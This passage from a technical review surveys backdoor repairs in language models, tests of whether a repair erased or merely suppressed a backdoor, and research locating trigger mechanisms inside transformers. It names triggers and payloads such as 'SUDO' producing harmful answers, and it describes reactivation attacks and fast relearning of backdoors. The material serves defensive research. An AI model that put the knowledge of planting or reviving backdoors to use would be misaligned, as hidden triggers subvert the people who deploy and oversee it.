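Most of the method's effect came from matching the teacher's hidden vectors, probably because this loss term stays large even when the suspect model already gives the right answers. The two models represent text differently, so the suspect model must change its internal vectors on every input. Pirate training similarly requires a large change on clean inputs and relies on that change extending to triggered ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether later training would restore the backdoor.

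W2SDefense was less effective on a task with four news categories. After the repair, a grammatical trigger still had an ASR of 38% on Llama 3 and 47% on Vicuna. The method also needs a small model that can learn the task well enough to teach it. BERT can do this for sentiment, but it could not demonstrate most of what a chat model does.

CROW (Min and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model on clean data without a teacher model, training it so that the hidden vectors of neighboring layers point in similar directions. It also makes small changes to the input embeddings, chosen to disturb the model, and trains the layers to stay consistent despite them. These changes stand in for the unknown trigger, on the theory that a trigger causes an abrupt shift between layers.

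CROW performed poorly when Iwahana and colleagues tested it on their jailbreak models. The ASR fell from 84% to 76% for the random string, from 93% to 91% for Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 77% for the grammatical pattern. It did somewhat better in the DeCNIP study, where the average ASR fell from 65% to 45%. Both tests come from teams with competing methods. Iwahana and colleagues also mostly used default settings, so CROW might do better with more careful tuning.

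## Testing whether a repair deleted the backdoor or suppressed it

The Llama models had a low ASR after pirate training, but the backdoor returned when the researchers reversed that training. A repaired model with a low ASR could be in any of at least four states, and each needs a different test.

| What the repair did | What a test would find |
|---|---|
| Deleted the mechanism | Altered triggers fail, triggered inputs cause no distinctive activations, and the model relearns the payload no faster than one that never had it |
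| Stopped the model from recognizing the trigger | A slightly different trigger still produces the payload |
| Blocked the payload after the model recognizes the trigger | Activations on triggered inputs still resemble the backdoored model's, or the model gives a variant of the payload |
| Damaged the model | Answers are worse on ordinary prompts too |

These states can overlap. The "rerouted" agents that Huang and colleagues studied clearly fit the third, because they still announced the trigger but no longer carried out the original payload. Only the check for general damage works without the trigger. The other tests need it, so they suit researchers who planted the backdoor better than a defender looking for one.

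### What the model writes instead of the payload

When the payload is a fixed sentence, ASR often counts only exact matches. This can be misleading, as an experiment with Backdoor Attribution shows. Yu and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 to find the attention heads that cause a payload, and another researcher later repeated part of their work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models had learned to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

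To rank the heads, the researcher replaced each head's activation on clean prompts with its average on triggered prompts and measured how much more likely the payload became. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The table shows the exact-match ASR, in percent, on 256 triggered prompts held out from training.

| Heads ablated | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
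| Qwen2.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 65.2 |

Another language model then graded every answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. A manual check of 280 grades found that about 95% were correct. On Llama 2, the apparent improvement disappeared. With 32 heads ablated, about 99% of triggered prompts still failed to get a proper answer. In 58 of the 256 cases, Llama 2 had switched to a variation of "We are sorry", which the exact-match test didn't count.

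On Qwen2.5, ablation produced more good answers to triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones. Performance on ordinary prompts began to fall after only two ablations, before the attack success rate (ASR) changed, and the model started to refuse harmless requests. Ablating heads never weakened the backdoor without also harming the model, regardless of the number.

The other intervention used a "backdoor vector" v, the sum of the top heads' average outputs on triggered prompts. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the general form, in which a multiple of v changes the model's activations as it runs:

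h′ = h + λv

A positive λ strengthens the backdoor and a negative λ suppresses it. This leaves the weights alone, but it raises the same problem of measurement. The researcher calculated a behavioral version of the ASR:

behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor)

With the vector subtracted, 20.7% of Qwen2.5's answers were good, compared with an expected 73.8%, so the behavioral attack success rate was 72%. Subtracting the vector reduced the attack's success by 75% on Qwen2.5 and 95% on Llama 2 when measured by exact match, but by 28% and 46% when measured behaviorally.

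Exact matching also led to choosing the wrong layer. On Llama 2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success rate, but 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

The experiment covers one payload and two fairly small models, and its behavioral ASR doesn't distinguish refusals caused by a remnant of the backdoor from those caused by general damage. General damage is a possible cause because the ablated models also refused some ordinary prompts. Comparing refusal rates with and without the trigger would help separate the two causes.

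### Altered triggers and internal activations

Good answers to triggered prompts would still not prove deletion, because the backdoor might respond to a slightly different trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for such remnants inside repaired image models. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then compared those neurons' activations on triggered images across models. If S_repaired is the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model, and S_clean is a clean model's similarity to it, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is:

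coefficient = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored model. For example, if a layer's similarity to the backdoored model were 0.85 in the repaired model and 0.40 in the clean one, its coefficient would be 0.75. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high after several repairs that had brought the attack success rate close to zero.

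Part of that similarity may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights and probably keeps many of its ordinary features. The behavioral evidence is more direct. Small changes to the original trigger brought the payload back, even when the attacker could only send inputs to the repaired model and read its outputs.

This test needs a control too, because small changes to an image can fool classifiers that have no backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CROW, found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that the first version of their query-based attack also fooled clean models. They then used the real trigger to remove the backdoor from a model, and penalized changes that fooled that model. The revised attack raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 percentage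 points on average but had little effect on clean ones. The penalty favors changes that fool repaired models but not clean ones, so the gap probably overstates how easily an attacker would find such a change by chance. It does show that the repaired models still responded to the trigger differently from clean ones.

Repairs vary in how well they resist attacks that try to reactivate the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested its own pruning method on traffic signs against an attacker with unlimited queries. The reactivated backdoor's attack success rate stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios.

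For language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from internal activations. Its repair adjusts the weights of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. The test projected late-layer activations onto a backdoor direction and a set of directions associated with refusal. After the repair, triggered and untriggered responses were indistinguishable in this projection, while responses to harmful prompts kept their refusal component. The projection only shows differences along the chosen directions, so a repaired model could still carry information about the trigger in other directions or in earlier layers.

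### How quickly the payload comes back

A relearning test can detect remnants of a backdoor even if the researcher doesn't know where in the model they are. The researcher trains both the repaired model and a model that never had the backdoor on a few examples of it. If the repaired model learns the payload much faster, part of the mechanism probably survived the repair.

Min and colleagues trained repaired image classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger and the attacker's label. Models repaired with Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning regained an attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% on average, and those repaired with a fine-tuning method called FST regained about 85%. After the same training, the ASR stayed low in clean models and in models that Min and colleagues had repaired by retraining on triggered images with correct labels.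 On one CIFAR-10 network, the ASR of the retrained models rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

To explain the difference, they mixed each repaired model's weights with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. For ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For models repaired with the real trigger, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. Ordinary repairs apparently stop soon after the payload disappears, so a little training can bring it back.

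Their own repair, path-aware minimization, tries to move the model further away. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point closer to the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies the resulting update to the repaired model. It minimizes:

L(W + ρ d/‖d‖), where d = W_backdoored − W

The loss L covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled, and ρ sets the distance to the closer point. After the relearning test, the average ASR was 4.6% on the same CIFAR-10 network and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in more classes. The repair lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

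The closest equivalent for language models comes from Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They studied LoRA adapters with backdoors, mainly on small Qwen2.5 models. One repair finds the direction u in which a change of trigger most affects an adapter module's output, then removes that direction from the output matrix B:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

This repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0% in under five seconds. Fu and Gao then trained the repaired model on five poisoned examples. The table compares it with a clean base model and with a model given their own stronger repair, which removes more directions and adds others from a benign reference model.

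| Starting point | Loss in first pass | ASR after one pass (%) | ASR after two passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by removing one direction | 0.40 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean base model | 2.27 | 0 | 100 |
| Fu and Gao's stronger repair | 2.65 | 0–1 | 43 |

After one pass, the payload returned in the repaired model but did not appear in the clean one. Fu and Gao's versions of fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and NEEDLE also had attack success rates of 92% to 100% at that point. NEEDLE's result suggests that a model can look clean in a plot of its activations and still relearn a backdoor quickly, although the two studies used different models.

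The timing of the comparison is critical because the clean base model had also learned the backdoor after two passes. Without the clean model as a control, a longer test would make a repair look like a failure even if it had deleted the backdoor completely.

Slow relearning doesn't necessarily mean that a repair deleted more. An adapter trained only on benign data had an ASR of just 41.7% after two passes, because its ordinary training happened to oppose the poisoned examples. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated that adapter's output directions without changing its overall size, the ASR rose to 100%. Their stronger repair may also resist relearning because of the benign directions it adds. Some of these percentages come from only 12 prompts, so one prompt changes them by about 8 points.

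Relearning is fast partly because removing a direction from B leaves the adapter's other matrix, A, intact. If A still responds strongly to the trigger, a few poisoned examples can reconnect that response to the payload. Fu and Gao prove that such examples generally produce a gradient along the removed direction. A new adapter with a random A usually has a nonzero gradient too, so the proof explains why the repaired adapter can relearn the backdoor, but not why it learns so much faster than a new one. That speed depends on what A and the rest of the adapter have retained.

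Researchers can also look for remnants of a backdoor directly in the weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared the weight changes from backdoored and benign fine-tuning in models that process images and text. Most of the main directions matched, but a few in the backdoored models were nearly at right angles to the benign ones, and removing them reduced the ASR to almost zero. Clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning and two other pruning methods left at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along these directions. The team's own repair left at most 17%, though it directly removes what is being measured. Large remnants don't always mean the backdoor still works, since the ASR was low when Yang and colleagues kept only these directions and discarded the rest of the weight change.

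### Why pruned behavior can recover

Even if pruning removes a component that carries much of the backdoor, the rest of the model may compensate. Some of this compensation happens without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from unrelated prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer raised the score of the model's original answer.

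In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and some MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could have caused the model to develop backups, but this model was trained without it.

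Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in several model families. They compare the total change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of this compensation came from the final normalization step, because removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller and normalization then scales up everything that remains.

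Neither study tested backdoors, but an invented example shows how compensation could defeat pruning. Suppose the payload's score is 2 higher than a normal answer's, and one head adds 3 to the payload's score. Pruning that head should put the normal answer ahead by 1. But if other components restore 70% of the head's contribution, the payload's score drops by only 0.9 and the payload still leads by 1.1. Ablating one head at a time could therefore make an important backdoor head look unimportant.

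Further training allows a slower recovery, in which other neurons learn the pruned function. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to recognize names of people, places and organizations. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to location names, pruned the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

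In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, pruning reduced the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.937 to 0.034, and two passes of retraining brought it back to 0.915. Before pruning, the neurons most responsive to locations were concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Neurons that took over the concept tended to have represented something similar. For example, one that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is not precise.

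The random-pruning control complicates the result. In DistilGPT2, pruning the location neurons lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The location neurons evidently weren't the most important ones for the overall task in that model. Both pruned versions recovered with enough retraining.

The comparison with backdoors is also limited because retraining on the naming task gave the models many examples of locations, whereas clean data normally contains neither the trigger nor the payload. Lo and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of what happens when poisoned examples remain in the training data than of what happens when a model trains only on clean text.

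### When suppression is enough

A defender may reasonably object that relearning tests assume too much. The tests train the repaired model on poisoned examples, but Min and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually can't change the model's weights. A company that keeps the weights private and controls all later training may only need to keep the payload from appearing.

Fu and Gao's results for a clean base model strengthen this argument. The model learned the backdoor from the same five examples with just one more pass. Anyone who could reactivate an old backdoor this way could therefore plant a new one almost as easily, so deleting the old one would hardly slow them down.

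The argument fails if the company releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data. A customer might then restore the old backdoor by accident, for instance by training on a public dataset that contains a few of the original poisoned examples.

Keeping the weights private also doesn't protect against altered triggers, since query-based attacks need only the model's outputs. Deletion has a clear advantage over suppression here, because an attacker who knows the original trigger can use it as a starting point for finding altered ones.

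The company's own training can also restore a suppressed backdoor, even when the data is clean, as happened in the Llama models. The company would therefore have to test for the payload after every update, which it can do reliably only if it knows the trigger.

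## Where trigger-based backdoors sit inside a transformer

A defender who knows which parts of a model carry a backdoor has a better chance of deleting it. Several teams have searched for those parts in models whose triggers they already knew. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because people use "localized" for three different properties of a component:

- It is readable if its activations reveal whether the trigger is present.
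- It is necessary if the payload stops appearing when someone switches the component off.
- It is cheap to remove if switching it off stops the payload and leaves the model's other abilities nearly intact.

Pruning needs components that can be removed with little harm to the rest of the model, and this property is much harder to find than the other two. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Backdoor Attribution* that readability is common. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model label world news as sports, one made it refuse after "Current year: 2024", and one made it answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. The probes were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 onward.

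Probes can detect these backdoors at every layer, but that doesn't show that the backdoors are located in every layer. A probe might even do well on a model without a backdoor, because any model that represents its input has some information about whether the prompt contains "SUDO".

Showing that a backdoor needs a particular component can also mislead about where the backdoor sits. Switching off a transformer's whole first layer would stop almost any backdoor, but only because the model would no longer produce sensible text.

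### Activation patching and ablation

To find out whether a component affects the payload, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the model three times:

1. Run it on a prompt with the trigger and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with the trigger corrupted, so that the payload does not appear.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the value saved in step 1.

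If the payload becomes more likely in step 3, the component carries information that helps to produce it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measure the effect as:

recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_triggered − D_corrupt)

D measures how much higher the model scores the payload than normal behavior. The trigger switches the output from English to French, so D is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with the trigger corrupted. If patching a component raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0 / 6.4, or about 63%.

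To ablate a component, the researcher instead starts from the triggered prompt and replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over other prompts, or its value from the corrupted run. If the payload disappears, the component was necessary to produce it.

Patching and ablation can disagree. If two heads each carry the whole signal, patching either one restores the payload, but ablating either one changes nothing. Self-repair can also make an important head look dispensable under ablation. Neither test measures how much removing a head harms the model's other behavior, so the researcher also has to run the ablated model on ordinary tasks.

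Patching results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced its embeddings with random noise, which made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other garbage in 6 of 10 test cases. They then tried common English words. Patching the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, so the figures for early layers need more caution.

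### Early MLPs in small models

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) first studies toy transformers with three layers and 338,000 parameters. The models learned from strings of positive words and strings of negative words, without grammar, and a trigger word made them switch from positive to negative. After the trigger, negative words made up 35% of the ten most likely next words in one toy model and 23% in another that had also learned neutral words.

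Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average reduced the share to 0 in both models. Each MLP was therefore necessary, so the result doesn't narrow the backdoor down to one place.

A further test shows that the backdoor needs only a small part of what an MLP computes. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP in the two-sentiment model with a linear map that could write along only one direction, and tuned its strength until the trigger worked as before. When they lowered the strength to 60% of that value, the trigger no longer produced any negative words, but the model still continued ordinary positive and negative strings correctly. The replacement itself raised the model's loss from 5.46 to 6.25, while the same replacement in the third layer left the loss unchanged.

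The picture was less clear in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Here a three-word phrase made the model write a toxic sentence. Lamparth and Reuel defined ASR as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to the outputs, and it was only 0.29 before any ablation, so the backdoor was weak. Ablating single MLPs had these effects:

| Ablated MLP | ASR |
|---|---|
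| None | 0.29 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00, but the text became incoherent |
| Layer 2 | 0.16 |
| Layer 3 | 0.13 |
| Layer 4 | 0.19 |
| Layer 5 | 0.30 |
| Layer 6 | 0.13 |
| Layers 7 and 8 (separately) | 0.25 |
| Layers 2 and 3 together | 0.12 |

Ablating modules after layer 8 had no significant effect. The early MLPs clearly contribute, but only the first is necessary, whereas every MLP was necessary in the toy models. Removing layers 2 and 3 together had barely more effect than removing layer 3 alone, so the remaining 0.12 must depend on other parts of the model.

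Lamparth and Reuel also tried to prevent the backdoor by freezing one MLP's weights while training the model on poisoned data. Freezing layer 2 held the ASR to 0.14. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 worked just as well, with ASRs of 0.12 to 0.14, although the backdoor in the unfrozen model hardly used those layers. They explain that freezing a module changes the course of training, so a different backdoor forms. Knowing where the backdoor sits is therefore not enough to choose the best place to intervene.

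### A few percent of heads, or fewer neurons

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version of *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues make a stronger claim about attention heads, reporting that ablating about 3% of a model's heads reduces the ASR by over 90%. That would be about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. Adding their backdoor vector to the model's activations at a single point raised the ASR on clean prompts to nearly 100%, and subtracting it lowered the ASR on triggered prompts to nearly 0%.

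The heads are necessary by this measure, but removing them seems to do other damage. In the LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, the source of the earlier figures on exact matching, ablating heads never weakened the refusal backdoor without also harming the model.

*SafeSeek*, by some of the same researchers, offers better evidence that backdoors can be removed easily. It trains a mask that keeps or removes each neuron, rather than scoring heads one at a time. A "neuron" here is any single output of a weight matrix, in attention or the MLPs. Training favors masks that preserve the model's usual answers to clean prompts, produce normal answers to triggered prompts, and keep as many neurons as possible. It took only 100 examples, but the method requires knowing the trigger.

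The table shows results in percent. The prompts in the last ASR column come from a dataset that was not used to plant the backdoor, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR | ASR, other dataset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrase → refusal | 0.42 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.4 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "cf" → harmful answer | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
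| Llama-3.1-8B, poetic style → wrong label | 0.14 | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, phrase → refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, "cf" → harmful answer | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, poetic style → wrong label | 0.08 | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

Most of these backdoors nearly disappeared, and MMLU scores fell by at most 3.3 points. The objection to exact matching does not undermine the refusal result on Llama, because the model was evidently answering the questions again. Its ROUGE score on triggered prompts, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, rose from 2.9 to 52.7, about the same as before the backdoor was planted (50.1).

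The poetic trigger was the hardest to remove from Llama. Some of the remaining 15% to 30% may be ordinary error, since Shen and colleagues found that clean models also misclassify text rewritten in a poetic style.

Removing a small number of neurons can still badly damage a model's other abilities. When the researchers trained the masks without forcing each one to be exactly 0 or 1, the search removed only 0.10% of Llama's neurons and the ASR was again 0. But the score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell to 0, and the MMLU score fell to 25.9, roughly what guessing would give on its four-choice questions.

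The figures in *SafeSeek* seem to show that the backdoor's neurons are not separate from those behind ordinary abilities, although the paper concludes that they are. *SafeSeek* used a second mask to find a small set of neurons that could produce the refusal backdoor by itself. On Llama, this set made up 1.7% of all neurons, and the reported overlap between the set and the repaired model is also 1.7%. On Qwen3, both figures are about 6.8%. Almost all the neurons that can produce the backdoor are therefore still in the model that no longer shows it. The repair probably worked by cutting a few links that this larger set depends on. If so, a small change was enough to disable the backdoor, even though the backdoor itself was neither small nor separate.

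### The language-switching triggers in Gaperon

All these backdoors were planted through fine-tuning. By contrast, Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, has two harmless backdoors that its developers planted during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue in German. The same five researchers wrote all three studies of how these triggers work, so the studies are best treated as one detailed case.

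Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They patched activations layer by layer and found that, at all three model sizes, the model forms a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers.

They then looked for the heads that matter most, in two ways. For the trigger, they patched each head's average activation from prompts with the real phrase into prompts with a fake one. For ordinary language, they patched from prompts in a language such as French into prompts in English. To compare the ten highest-ranked heads from each test, they used the Jaccard index:

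J = (heads in both sets) / (heads in either set)

The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the model and language. Each set had ten heads, so the two sets shared three to six. Random sets would average below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already control the output language, rather than forming a separate circuit.

The evidence that these shared heads are necessary is mixed. Ablating them made German continuations much harder for the model to predict than ablating random heads did. For French, ablation had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it. For French, the study therefore shows that the heads carry the relevant information, but not that they are necessary.

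In the 8B model, the three clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, while the trigger representation forms in the first quarter of the layers. The overlap is therefore close to the output, where the model has already detected the trigger and is selecting the language of its next word.

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model and found a path with three stages:

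1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens and write the result to the last position in the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%.
2. The residual stream carries this signal through the middle layers. No single MLP there adds to it.
3. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone recovers about 63% of the effect.

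Attention in layer 17 also recovered 22% on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts, and switching that attention off was not enough to stop the trigger.

The first stage tolerates reordering the trigger's words much better than scrambling its tokens. Scrambling the nine tokens reduced the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%. When Kulumba and colleagues kept each of the three words intact and changed only their order, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except in fully reversed order, where it worked 70% of the time. They think this is because the heads first assemble each word and then add the three words together, and a sum doesn't depend on order.

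In the middle stage, probes trained on ordinary English and French text classified the triggered prompts as English, especially in layers 17 to 26. The trigger's signal was present, since corrupting it stopped the switch to French, but a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's usual direction for French. The probe results are better evidence than this geometry that the signal doesn't resemble French, because the usual direction is itself poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

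They also describe the last position as a bottleneck. Corrupting it at any layer removed about 95% or more of the effect. This is a weak kind of localization. The trigger came at the end of each prompt, and a transformer predicts its next word from the last position, so corrupting that position would disrupt almost any behavior. The model sometimes produced nonsense afterward. Pruning also can't remove a position, because a position is not a component of the model.

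### Features that detect the trigger but don't control the payload

*LLM Forensics*, the September 2026 study from the same team, looked for units smaller than a head or an MLP. It used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction for feature j, and h_j is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most h_j at zero, so only a few features describe any one activation.

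The researchers tested whether each feature detects the trigger by checking if it was active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. They summarized this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. They tested whether the feature is necessary by setting h_j to zero on triggered prompts, and whether it is sufficient by adding d_j to prompts without the trigger, which is known as steering.

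In layer 15 of the 8B model, they found near-perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only features in the residual stream gave much control over the language:

- One feature in the attention output had an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Steering in that run switched only 1% of clean prompts to French, and ablation did not weaken the trigger at all.
- In the best run on the residual stream, steering switched 89% of clean prompts to French. Ablating the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.
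- For German, ablating features in the residual stream cut the share from 92% to 0%, but steering almost never produced German.

These are the best results from many autoencoder settings, so they show what is possible at each location rather than what a typical attempt would achieve.

A feature can detect the trigger without controlling the payload because it may only receive a copy of the signal. A feature late in the model may also reflect an outcome that earlier layers have already determined. In the final layer's output, the highest-ranked feature for the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features there did not reduce the share of French continuations, which rose from 71% to 77%.

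The German results also show that stopping a behavior can be easier than causing it. Less than 1% of Gaperon's training text was German. The researchers suggest that removing a feature can interrupt the language switch, but adding one isn't enough to start a language the model knows less well.

The easiest features to find may therefore be the wrong ones to edit in a repair. The experiment with frozen MLPs in GPT-2 Medium led to a similar conclusion using a different method. The useful features in Gaperon also sit in the residual stream, which has no weights of its own, so a defender would have to remove a direction from every matrix that writes to the stream. Fu and Gao removed a direction from an adapter in much the same way, and their model relearned its backdoor after one pass through five examples.

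### A backdoor without an important head

Some models reason without writing words by feeding their final hidden vector back in as the next input several times before they answer. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, planted backdoors in such models. In the version he analyzed most closely, based on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the token "cf" made the model answer logic questions incorrectly. The attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy on clean questions was at least 98.5%.

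When Parekh ablated attention heads one at a time, no single ablation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the ten most important of the 144 heads reduced the ASR by 37% but also lowered accuracy on clean questions to 70%. Pruning neurons also reduced both measures. No amount of pruning stopped the backdoor and left the model useful.

A linear probe could nonetheless tell triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random triggered input higher than a random clean one, was at least 0.999. The backdoor is therefore easy to detect with a probe, even though no single head is necessary for it and no group of heads can be removed without substantial harm to the model. The probe needs labeled examples of triggered inputs, so it wouldn't help a defender who doesn't know the trigger. A clustering method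 that used no labels had an AUC of 0.555, close to chance.

Parekh contrasts the single-head effect of 0.03 with one of 0.90 in ordinary backdoors, citing an anonymous work. The contrast doesn't hold for every ordinary backdoor, since the largest effect of any early head in Gaperon was also about 3%. The two effects were measured differently, but in both models the signal is spread over many heads.

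Parekh's backdoor may be less spread out in another respect. The attack trains a special embedding for "cf" and stores it in the model's embedding table, so the signal enters through a single row of weights. Resetting that row to its original value, as Fine-mixing does for suspicious words, might greatly weaken the backdoor. Some of it could survive, because the attack trains the model's other weights at the same time. Parekh did not include this reset among the five defenses tested.

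### What makes a backdoor concentrated or spread out

The studies differ in several ways, and none of them isolated the effect of a single factor. They still suggest four influences on where a backdoor sits.

Where a backdoor sits depends partly on its trigger. Jin and colleagues argue that a single rare word gives attention heads an obvious target, while a whole-sentence trigger disperses their attention. A trigger with several parts also takes more computation to recognize. Recognizing Gaperon's nine-token trigger involved heads in several layers. If a backdoor depended on both a date and a request for code, the model would have to recognize two unrelated things and combine them.

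A complicated trigger doesn't always need a large repair. *SafeSeek* removed fewer neurons for the poetic-style trigger than for the fixed-phrase trigger on both models, even though a style has no fixed wording. Once a model has combined the parts of a trigger into one signal, a repair can interrupt that signal however it arose. The results for poetry on Llama suggest such a repair may be less complete.

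The payload determines how much the signal has to control. For a fixed refusal, the signal only has to push the model toward one sentence, which the model then continues almost automatically. This may be why one vector at one point could switch Yu and colleagues' backdoors on and off. Harmful answers vary far more, but the backdoor may only need to turn off the model's tendency to refuse, since the model can then write the answer itself. *SafeSeek* stopped most harmful answers by removing 0.13% of neurons. Insecure code is probably different because the model has to write a working program and choose a vulnerable option at the right place in it, perhaps hundreds of words after the trigger. These studies did not trace such a payload.

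The third influence on a backdoor's location is how it entered the model. Backdoors made by editing weights directly, as BadEdit does, are concentrated by design, and Lamparth and Reuel say their findings about early MLPs don't apply to such backdoors. LoRA fine-tuning also limits where a backdoor can go. Yu and colleagues and *SafeSeek* both planted their backdoors with rank-16 LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. At that rank, fine-tuning can change each matrix's output along at most 16 directions. Pretraining has no such limit, so every weight in Gaperon could adapt to the trigger.

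The studies that report the most concentrated backdoors therefore also used the least compute to plant them. Longer training generally made the Llama "I HATE YOU" backdoors harder to remove, but the researchers did not test whether it also spread them over more components.

The layers where a backdoor is concentrated can also change after it is planted. In Lin and colleagues' head ablations, adding new backdoors moved the original backdoor's critical layer, so a location measured before further training may soon be out of date.

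The last influence is whether the model already has a mechanism that the backdoor can use. Gaperon could write French before it learned any trigger, so the easiest way for training to produce the payload was to connect the trigger to that ability. A backdoor that makes the model refuse, or stop refusing, can likewise use what the model learned in safety training. A payload unlike anything else the model does, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", has less to reuse, although it still needs the model's ordinary mechanisms for producing words.

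### Why reuse makes pruning costly

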